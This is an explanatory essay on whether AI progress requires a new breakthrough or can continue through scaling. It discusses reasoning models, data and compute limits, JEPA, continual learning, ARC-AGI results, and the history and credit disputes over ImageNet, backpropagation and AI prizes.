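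Reinforcement learning makes the steps of successful attempts more likely, and over many rounds an LLM trained this way learns to try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. People who believe in scale call this a refinement because the network is still a transformer, reinforcement learning is older than LLMs, and GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing. Pachocki says this ability motivated the later work on eliciting such reasoning. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning improves with scale much as pre-training does.

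People who think progress depends on new ideas can reply that larger models alone had not produced these results. Someone had to see that a model could learn to think for longer and find a way to train it to do so. Anyone who extrapolated from pre-training alone in 2023 would have badly underestimated how good models would be at mathematics in 2025.

Both descriptions are accurate. Reasoning models are evidence against the claim that bigger pre-training runs would have been enough, but they support the wider claim that growth can continue without another breakthrough like deep learning. Laboratories built them from parts they already had and released the first less than two years after GPT-4.

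### Data, compute and the price of thinking

The AI100 panel makes the most prominent recent case against relying on scale. It credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but it also found shortages of data and affordable compute. According to Smith, these shortages are now "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Inference-time compute is the calculation a model does while answering, so the panel may be describing scaling at another stage as much as the end of scaling.

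The scaling formula shows why a shortage of data would matter. If a developer had only 2 trillion tokens and kept enlarging the model, the loss from limited size would shrink towards zero, but the 0.148 from limited data would remain, so the total loss could not fall below 1.84. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the world's usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. The last row of the table uses 20 trillion, so another tenfold increase, to 200 trillion, would use most of that stock.

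Developers can train on the same text several times and on text that models have written. Reinforcement learning also produces new training data, because a model can learn from each attempt at a problem, at least where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's loss curve suggests that a shortage of text had not stopped progress by late 2026, at least in predicting code. Scaling has also kept working before when experts doubted it would. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, asked in a November lecture on the report why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

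Compute is harder to increase. The panel writes that investment in data centres and chips has already surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Constantin adds that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Supporters answer that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, small improvements account for much of the acceleration, though how much would have to be measured.

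Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a more specific worry about reasoning models. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concluded from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that a gain which took 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Laboratories could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their training bill. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another 10,000-fold increase is unaffordable, and further gains have to come largely from longer thinking, which customers pay for with each answer.

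These bills appear to shrink quickly. Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Even at the slowest rate, an answer that costs $90 today would cost $10 in a year and about $1 in two. Falling prices are a convincing reply for anyone who wants to use abilities that models already have. They help less with Ord's worry about growth, because a laboratory trying to go beyond today's best results has to pay for the longest thinking before the price has fallen.

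## The view that a new idea is still missing

Most researchers who think AI lacks an important idea accept that scaling still makes models better, but they doubt that it will produce a machine that learns as well as a person does. They disagree about what is missing. Several run companies founded to find it, so they have a financial interest in being right, as do the laboratories that rely on scale.

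### Sutskever on learning that doesn't carry over

Ilya Sutskever helped to show how well scaling works. He co-created AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built its early GPT models. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

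Sutskever finds it strange that models do well on hard tests but still make basic mistakes. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more problems. He also suspects that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

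Sutskever accepts that evolution has prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those from little practice too. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning. This is a good argument that such a method exists, but weaker evidence that researchers can find it as a single idea, since evolution may have reached it through a great many small adjustments. Sutskever also grants that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would make the method harder to copy.

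Sutskever was willing to discuss one partial remedy, value functions. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates how well the model is doing along the way. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can learn from the mistake at once, without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but they are not the missing idea, because he said that anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly.

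Sutskever has views on what is needed but would not disclose them, so outsiders can judge only his account of the problem. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion by then. He argued that this was enough to test a new idea, because AlexNet needed only two graphics processors and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel pointed out that people were convinced by the transformer only as it kept working with more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

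Sutskever said in the interview that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but also that they would keep improving without becoming the real thing. Many people noticed only the first remark. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that within days he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore compatible with his view. It counts more against his remark in the interview that he did not expect a hundred times more scale to transform everything, although nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of that progress came from scale.

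### LeCun and prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun objects to training models to predict every detail of their data, such as each word of a text or each pixel of a video. Suppose a camera films a hand pushing a cup across a table, with a tree moving in the wind outside the window. A model can predict where the cup will go, but it can't predict how each leaf will move, and a model trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves.

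LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the scene instead of the scene itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta on which LeCun was a co-author, trained a video version in these steps:

1. The training program cuts a video into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that summarise their content.
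3. A second network, the predictor, receives those numbers and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the numbers that would summarise the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole video and produces the correct numbers for comparison.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The quantity to reduce is

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

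where *x* is the video with blocks hidden, *y* is the full video, Δ marks the hidden positions, *E* is the encoder, *Ē* is its slow copy and *P* is the predictor. The double bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences. If the predicted summary is (0.2, 0.7) and the correct one is (0.3, 0.5), the error is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3.

This method would fail if the encoder gave every video the same summary, because its predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues set the slow copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's past weights instead of correcting them directly, so the encoder and the copy cannot simply adjust to each other at each step.

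They trained the encoder, which had up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of its movements. The predictor learned what the next frame's summary would be if the arm made a given movement.

To use the model, a researcher supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as the cup in its new place. The program predicts the summary that each of hundreds of possible movements would lead to, and selects the movement whose predicted summary is closest to that of the photograph. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes another picture and the program plans again.

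Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million of these recordings before they adapted it to the same kind of arm. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 robot model |
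|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, the difference for placing a cup (16 successes against 3) is far too large to be luck, but the one for moving a box (15 against 14) could easily be chance. The robot also succeeded more often at placing the box than at only grasping it, possibly because the longer task came with extra photographs of the intermediate steps.

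A second comparison is more relevant to LeCun's claim. Cosmos, a model from the chip company Nvidia, also predicts the results of movements, but by generating video. In one of the laboratories, it took four minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up and place the cup or the box. The V-JEPA 2 model took 16 seconds per movement and placed the cup in 80 percent of trials and the box in 50 percent. Its speed also let it consider ten times as many movements in each round of planning. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report controlling a robot with Cosmos, so a team with more experience of it might have done better.

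The tasks were short, and the researchers had to supply the intermediate photographs and move the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The result is good evidence that predicting summaries is useful for controlling a robot, but it doesn't show that progress requires abandoning current methods. The encoder and both predictors are transformers, and the team improved the encoder with more data, more parameters, longer training and higher-resolution video. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. This is a change in what a network predicts, which a supporter of scaling could readily adopt.

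According to Transformer, LeCun's company AMI Labs wants models that predict the consequences of actions in general, so that a system could break a goal such as entering a new market into smaller and smaller steps. V-JEPA 2 has helped a robot move cups, but it provides no evidence about whether a system could plan for goals of that kind.

### Sutton and Hooker on learning that never stops

The weights of an LLM normally stay fixed after release. If a user corrects it on Monday, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless the correction is in the text it receives. Richard Sutton instead wants systems that learn from their own experience.

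Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one part of this in the 1980s. In temporal-difference learning, a system corrects each estimate using the next one instead of waiting for the final result. Suppose a courier expects a trip to take 30 minutes. After 10 minutes he reaches a traffic jam and expects to need another 35. He can tell at once that his first estimate was 15 minutes too low. The rule is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

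Here *V*(*s*) is the old estimate of 30 minutes, *r* is the 10 minutes that have passed, *V*(*s*′) is the new estimate of 35 minutes, and *α* is the fraction of the correction to apply. If *α* is 0.1, the courier's estimate for the next such trip rises to 31.5 minutes. This is a standard way to learn the value functions that Sutskever described, and Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm. But the algorithm doesn't solve the whole problem, because neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones.

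Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, wants a similar kind of learning for more practical reasons. In a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she complained that companies ship one model to billions of people, who then have to contort their requests to make it work. She said that people keep learning after they leave school, while a model stops learning once it is released.

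Her company, Adaption Labs, is trying to change a model's behaviour as soon as a user gives feedback, without retraining it. It can do this by adjusting some weights directly or changing how the model selects its words. Hooker distinguishes this from putting more history into the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. The company also wants to spend less compute on easy questions. But she says that what people now call continual learning is mostly retraining on more data, and that researchers still have to work out how to do it efficiently.

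Hooker also said that the transformer was "dead" as something to enlarge. That now looks wrong, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster after February 2026. She may still be right in her narrower prediction that nobody would make a model four times larger in the following year, since we can't tell a model's size from its loss. She disagrees with Sutton and Sutskever more about how far away the goal is than about the goal itself. She thinks reinforcement learning and longer thinking still have a lot to offer, and that it is very hard to move away from deep neural networks. The advance she wants could be much smaller than deep learning was.

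### Marcus and explicit rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) for combining neural networks with the older approach of explicit symbols and rules. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a program can apply a rule to it whatever its value. The rule *x* = *y* + 2 works for any *y*, including numbers nobody has tried. A network that has learned addition only from examples may do well on numbers like those in its training data and badly on much larger ones.

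Marcus gave several reasons for a hybrid. People have already written down much of what they know in symbols, and it seems wasteful to make a network relearn all of it. Symbolic programs are more reliable than networks at arithmetic and at representing how parts make up a whole. Engineers can also inspect and verify them, which matters when an error could kill someone.

Marcus's main experimental evidence was the 2021 NetHack Challenge. NetHack is an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon newly generated for each game, so memorising the map is useless. The best symbolic program scored about three times as high as the best deep-learning entry. He also pointed to AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins using carefully designed, built-in ways of representing molecules.

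Since then, loose hybrids have become common. LLMs write and run programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Marcus can fairly count this as support for his view that networks work better with symbols. But developers made these hybrids by training LLMs to use tools, without building symbols into the network. The dispute is now whether learning to use symbols is enough. If it is, Marcus was right that AI needed symbols but wrong that deep learning was near its limits.

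### Chollet and problems nobody has practised

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it knew and how much it had practised beforehand.

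Chollet built a test called ARC, later ARC-AGI, to expose the difference. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, every loose block might fall until it lands on another. The puzzles rely on things young children understand, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle follows a different rule, and Chollet kept the final test puzzles private, so that a system could not score well by memorising answers. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the test, and Ndea, a company that tries to combine deep learning with automatic program writing. Marcus recommends a similar approach.

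OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 largely solved the first version at the end of 2024. The second version, released in March 2025, had puzzles that combined several rules. Leading models first scored in the low single digits, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77 percent in February 2026.

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that a system must explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules and goal without instructions. The score also depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, who could solve every game. ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.5 percent for the leading models at release, and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra and published two scores, 62.7 percent and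 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both cases used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses a long history so that the model can reuse it. The second harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the test compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

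Memory made more difference than thinking time. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. TNW also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and better memory.

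The two results don't settle whether the memory system should count as part of the learner. A person playing a new game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same. If the memory system does count, the standard harness greatly understates what Astra can do. But comparing models from different companies requires the same conditions for all of them, and 62.7 percent is the fairer figure for that purpose.

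Even a score of 99.9 percent would leave Chollet's original question partly unanswered. The test counts the actions a system takes inside each game, but not the training it had beforehand. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It may have become a good general learner, or it may be like Sutskever's first student, with so much practice at so many things that few games are really new to it. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, favoured the more generous reading and called the result a "step change" in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments. ARC Prize has also said that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

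ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. It produced something like the world model LeCun wants, in something like the symbols Marcus wants, although it came from a company that builds LLMs. This is the best evidence so far that a system can acquire such abilities through training, without a designer building them in.

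### Altman's bet on another architecture

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to join the critics in early 2026. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find". Altman thought it would bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs, the earlier networks that read text one word at a time. He advised his audience to use AI to help look for it.

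Marcus took this as an admission that AGI needs a new architecture, but Altman's words don't go that far. He was answering a question about which underrated area of AI might suddenly take off, and someone can expect a better design to exist without thinking progress depends on it. He apparently made the remark at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, on 14 February. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports him telling students there that anyone in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. He can hardly have meant that AGI needed an architecture nobody had found, unless he expected someone to find it very soon.

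OpenAI's later statements also count against Marcus's reading. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's core language models were the right architecture to bet on. At another Stanford event, Altman called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He conceded that on very long tasks that need good judgement, LLMs "seem much worse than people". His remark about a new architecture is more surprising than his defence of scaling, given OpenAI's stake in its current approach, but the remark is still only a bet.

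### Abilities that came without a new idea

Deep learning has often gained abilities that critics said it would not. In his 2022 essay, Marcus described giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus took such errors as a sign that larger models would become more fluent without understanding everyday life. Kai-Fu Lee and the AI100 panel of 2021 also doubted that AI would soon acquire common sense. LLMs then acquired a good deal of it, and later models solved puzzles that Chollet had designed to be hard for them. These cases make it reasonable to be sceptical of claims that the next ability needs a breakthrough.

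The critics can answer that new ideas did arrive. According to *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), some researchers felt around the time of GPT-4 that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use followed. The article raises the question of where the field would be if everyone had decided three years earlier that nothing else was needed. It quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of his company's effort goes into scaling, which leaves much of it for other work. But reasoning and tool use were additions to LLMs, so they are weak evidence that the field needs an idea as big as deep learning.

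Sutskever, by contrast, expects models built with present methods to keep gaining abilities, but he claims that they need far too much experience to learn each one. New abilities and most benchmark results are therefore not evidence against his view. The view is also hard to test, because laboratories rarely publish how much practice a model had at a given skill.

He also argues that people prove a better way of learning is possible. They do, but AI may not need one. Transformer points out that with enough data LLMs could reach AGI, by any definition, before any of the alternatives is ready. Driving shows how much a system can learn from sheer quantity of experience. The same article says that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while its author learned to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo could afford all that practice because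 driving is one skill with an enormous market. A machine meant to learn any job within weeks of starting it could not get that much practice at each one, and the case for a missing idea is most convincing for such a machine.

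## How past breakthroughs are counted and credited

People who say AI needs another breakthrough like deep learning are usually thinking of the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a neural network beat every other entry by a wide margin. But the winning team combined decades-old methods with photographs other people had collected and chips designed for video games. Anyone who draws a lesson from 2012 about the next breakthrough has to decide which of these made the difference.

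### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. Its creators started a yearly contest in 2010, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each team trained a program on more than a million photographs, then used it to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A photograph may show a cup, a plate and a spoon but have only one official label, so the program could make five guesses for each photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

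AlexNet, the entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, was a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to detect the rim of a cup can detect it anywhere in the picture. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, trained on graphics processors.

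Their best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues also report 16.4 percent for a version trained only on the contest's own photographs. The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8 percent.

Quartz reported that the Toronto team was the first to break 75 percent accuracy. This is true if an answer counts as correct when any of the network's five guesses is right, but it understates the result, because the team reached almost 85 percent and the 2011 winner had already reached 74.2 percent. If only the first guess counted, the claim would be false, since the network's first guess was wrong about 40 percent of the time on photographs from the 2010 contest.

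The winning error kept falling, to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2012 network removed a little over a third of the previous winner's errors, and the winners of the next three years removed nearly four-fifths of those that remained. Kai-Fu Lee could call these later winners applications of a single breakthrough, since they all used deep networks too, but someone who counts by results could say that the refinements achieved more than the breakthrough did.

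### The age of the methods

The most important of the old methods is backpropagation, which works out the correction for every weight in a single pass from the output back to the input. A training program could instead alter one weight at a time and run the network again, but with 60 million weights that would take 60 million runs for each round of corrections.

For example, take a network with one weight in each of two layers. The first layer computes *h* = *w*₁*x* and the second computes *y* = *w*₂*h*. If *x* is 2, *w*₁ is 0.5 and *w*₂ is 0.2, then *h* is 1 and the output *y* is 0.2. Suppose the right answer *t* is 1, and the error is *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)². Then

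∂*L*/∂*w*₂ = (*y* − *t*) × *h* = −0.8 × 1 = −0.8

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = (*y* − *t*) × *w*₂ × *x* = −0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = −0.32

Both results are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The program calculates *y* − *t* once and reuses it for the earlier layer. In a deep network, each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, which saves a great deal of computation.

In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) credits the Finnish researcher Seppo Linnainmaa with first publishing backpropagation, in 1970. He credits Kunihiko Fukushima with the basic convolutional design, in 1979. In 1969, Fukushima had also introduced the simple kind of unit that AlexNet later used. Schmidhuber traces dropout, a way of stopping a network from memorising its training examples, to a 1990 proposal. AlexNet's Toronto team chose these parts well and made them work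 together at an unusually large scale, but few of them were new.

The case for crediting methods is still strong among the teams of 2012. They all had the same photographs, and any of them could have bought graphics processors, so neither explains by itself why Toronto beat the runner-up by 11 points. The case for crediting the photographs and computing power is stronger when 2012 is compared with 1990, because researchers already had most of the methods by then but lacked the other two.

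### The case for datasets

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, believed that showing algorithms more data mattered more than perfecting them. Her team took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, which groups English words by meaning. They used search engines to find pictures for each category and paid people online to check them. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The best-known earlier contest used 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs in 2010. A network with 60 million weights could probably have memorised a set that small without learning to recognise much.

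The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a more general case in 2016, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each of six famous advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been proposed and the main dataset had become available.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
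| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data may have held these advances back, because they came much sooner after the datasets than after the algorithms. But he chose six well-known successes. To test the idea, he would also need to look at large datasets that led to no advance and at algorithms that worked within a year or two.

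He also dated algorithms and datasets differently. He counted each algorithm's age from its original proposal, even though the systems used variants, but he counted the age of Watson's dataset, which included Wikipedia, from its latest update. The 2014 image recogniser used a convolutional network, so he dated its algorithm to 25 years earlier. If he had counted from AlexNet, the algorithm would have been two years old and the dataset four, making the algorithm the newer of the two.

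The ImageNet contest fits Wissner-Gross's argument poorly. Its training photographs were available from 2010, but the winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent that year to 6.7 percent in 2014. The data made this improvement possible, but better methods and faster chips must account for most of it. Chess is also a doubtful example, because computing power drove much of the progress there, as Sutton argued, and Wissner-Gross did not measure computing power.

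In his essay, he guessed that researchers might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to pass exams written for people, and might only need to train them on the right data. That guess has held up fairly well, since LLMs now pass many such exams and text from the internet was essential to that. But they also needed the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2016.

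### The case for hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades before it won.

An ordinary computer processor handles complicated instructions well, but it works through them largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel. A neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications that don't depend on one another. Graphics processors, or GPUs, can do many of these at once because games require them to calculate many points on the screen at the same time. Researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, other researchers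 did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too, because until the mid-1990s most students of AI learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write. Some engineers built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but these machines either favoured logic programs or had too few customers to pay for new versions.

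This history makes it very plausible that hardware delayed deep learning. Jeffrey Dean reports in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that GPUs sped up neural networks by a factor of nearly 20 in one early experiment and up to 72.6 in another. Ordinary processors, if they had kept doubling in speed every two years, would have needed roughly nine to twelve years to match those gains. Most of the millionfold increase in computing power since 1990 that Dean thought necessary must therefore have come from the general improvement of computers.

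Hooker told The Indian Express in February 2026 that 2012 was a "lucky collision" between GPUs and deep networks. It was lucky because nobody designed GPUs to run deep networks. But on these figures, the luck may have brought the result forward by about a decade, and researchers would probably have reached it eventually if they had kept trying.

Hooker's more ambitious claim is that today's winning methods may have beaten better ones. This is much harder to show, as she acknowledges, because one would need to know how a losing idea would have done on chips that suited it. Her example is capsule networks, which are designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, and they may be a neglected breakthrough or just a poor design. If laboratories test every new method on chips that suit the old one, they could mistake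 a good method for a failure.

### Prizes and the dispute over priority

The largest prizes have gone to people who worked on methods. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield, a physicist who in 1982 designed a network that could restore a damaged pattern from memory.

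Schmidhuber has objected to both awards, saying that the winners republished other people's ideas without citing them, even in later surveys. Besides Linnainmaa and Fukushima, his main example is Alexey Ivakhnenko, who worked in Soviet Ukraine. In 1965, Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a way to train networks of many layers. They added one layer at a time, fitted its weights by regression, and used a separate set of examples to remove unhelpful units. By 1971, Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. If deep learning means training a network with many layers, Ivakhnenko and Lapa had a method for it 47 years before AlexNet.

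Schmidhuber also makes claims for his own group. In 2011, his colleague Dan Cireşan and others trained DanNet, a fast convolutional network, on GPUs. It won four image-recognition contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, including one for reading traffic signs, where it did better than people. These wins show that the combination behind AlexNet was already working before the ImageNet result. But the contests were more specialised, and sorting photographs into 1,000 everyday categories was a more convincing test of a general method. Schmidhuber admits his conflict of interest and says it is his duty to record the history anyway.

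The argument became public in 2020, after Honda gave Hinton a prize and credited him with creating backpropagation. Schmidhuber published a critique of the award, listing six attributions he called false or misleading. According to Synced (2020), Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." In a later interview with the University of Edinburgh, he said only that he had been "involved in introducing" it and had shown that it learned good representations for words.

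The Nobel committee took a similar view in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It wrote that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had "reinvented" in 1986 a scheme that others had already used on related problems, and it cited Linnainmaa and the American researcher Paul Werbos. The committee considered it more important that the three had shown that a network with a hidden layer, between the input and output, could learn tasks that are impossible without such a layer. It also mentioned Fukushima and Schmidhuber, but not Ivakhnenko.

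There is little disagreement about who published backpropagation first, and the different dates people give mostly reflect different definitions. Hooker gives 1963, for early work on control systems, and 1976, when Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis appeared in a journal. People who mean the general algorithm will choose 1970, while those who mean the demonstration that networks could learn useful features with it have good reason to choose 1986.

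LeCun and Schmidhuber disagree about what deserves credit. LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber thinks anyone who has "the germ of an idea" deserves credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber answered that publication dates settle priority in science, and that Einstein did not have to build satellite navigation to deserve credit for relativity. Gary Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, sides with the earlier inventors. He thinks Werbos came first, even though Werbos promoted his work poorly.

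Both principles are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. Dates show who had an idea first, but not who worked out that it was important or who persuaded others to use it. A prize committee may reasonably reward any of these, provided it says which. The Nobel committee's explanation largely does this, but Honda's statement did not.

Schmidhuber made his most serious charge in a March 2025 mailing-list post, *IAIFI Research Panel*, where he called the physics award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". An earlier publication date doesn't prove that someone copied, because researchers often rediscover ideas independently. Schmidhuber allows that the original omissions may have been unintentional. His complaint is stronger where he says that the laureates left out the earlier work even in later surveys, a fault in scholarship that anyone can check by reading them. According to the University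 of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton described the Nobel as recognition of "a large community" and named Rumelhart and Terrence Sejnowski as his mentors.

The committee's choice of achievements also shows how hard it is to identify the idea behind a breakthrough. The committee gave prominence to the Boltzmann machine, a network that Hinton and Sejnowski developed from Hopfield's. In 2006 Hinton used a simpler version to prepare the layers of deep networks for training, one at a time, which convinced many researchers that deep networks could work. But Schmidhuber's group showed in 2010 that this preparation was unnecessary for important applications, and AlexNet did without it. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewer that Boltzmann machines were a great idea that "never worked that well".

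### Four ways to count

Writers have drawn up very different lists of breakthroughs from the same history. Scott Alexander listed six landmarks on the way to LLMs in his Astral Codex Ten essay. In a 2017 essay on her site, srconstantin, the writer Sarah Constantin distinguished major from minor advances and argued that human-level AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a single development that took about sixty years.

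| List | What it includes | AlphaGo (2016) | Transformer (2017) | Reasoning models (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2018 | Deep learning (2012) | An application | Not counted | Too late for the list; an application by the same standard |
| Alexander, 2026 | Neural networks (1950s); networks with several layers (1967); modern deep learning (2010); transformers and LLMs (2017); chatbots trained on human ratings (2022); written-out reasoning (2024) | Not listed | A landmark | A landmark |
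| Constantin, 2017 | Major: neural networks (1957), backpropagation (1974). Minor: LSTMs (1997), convolutional networks (1998), neural Turing machines (2016) | Go is one of several specific tasks that machines do well | Too late for the list; minor by the same standard | Too late for the list; probably minor |
| Brooks | A model of the neuron (1943), its standard form (1960), convolution with backpropagation, deep networks (2012), LLMs | Not mentioned | Not named, but part of the road to LLMs | Not mentioned; probably a "tweak" |

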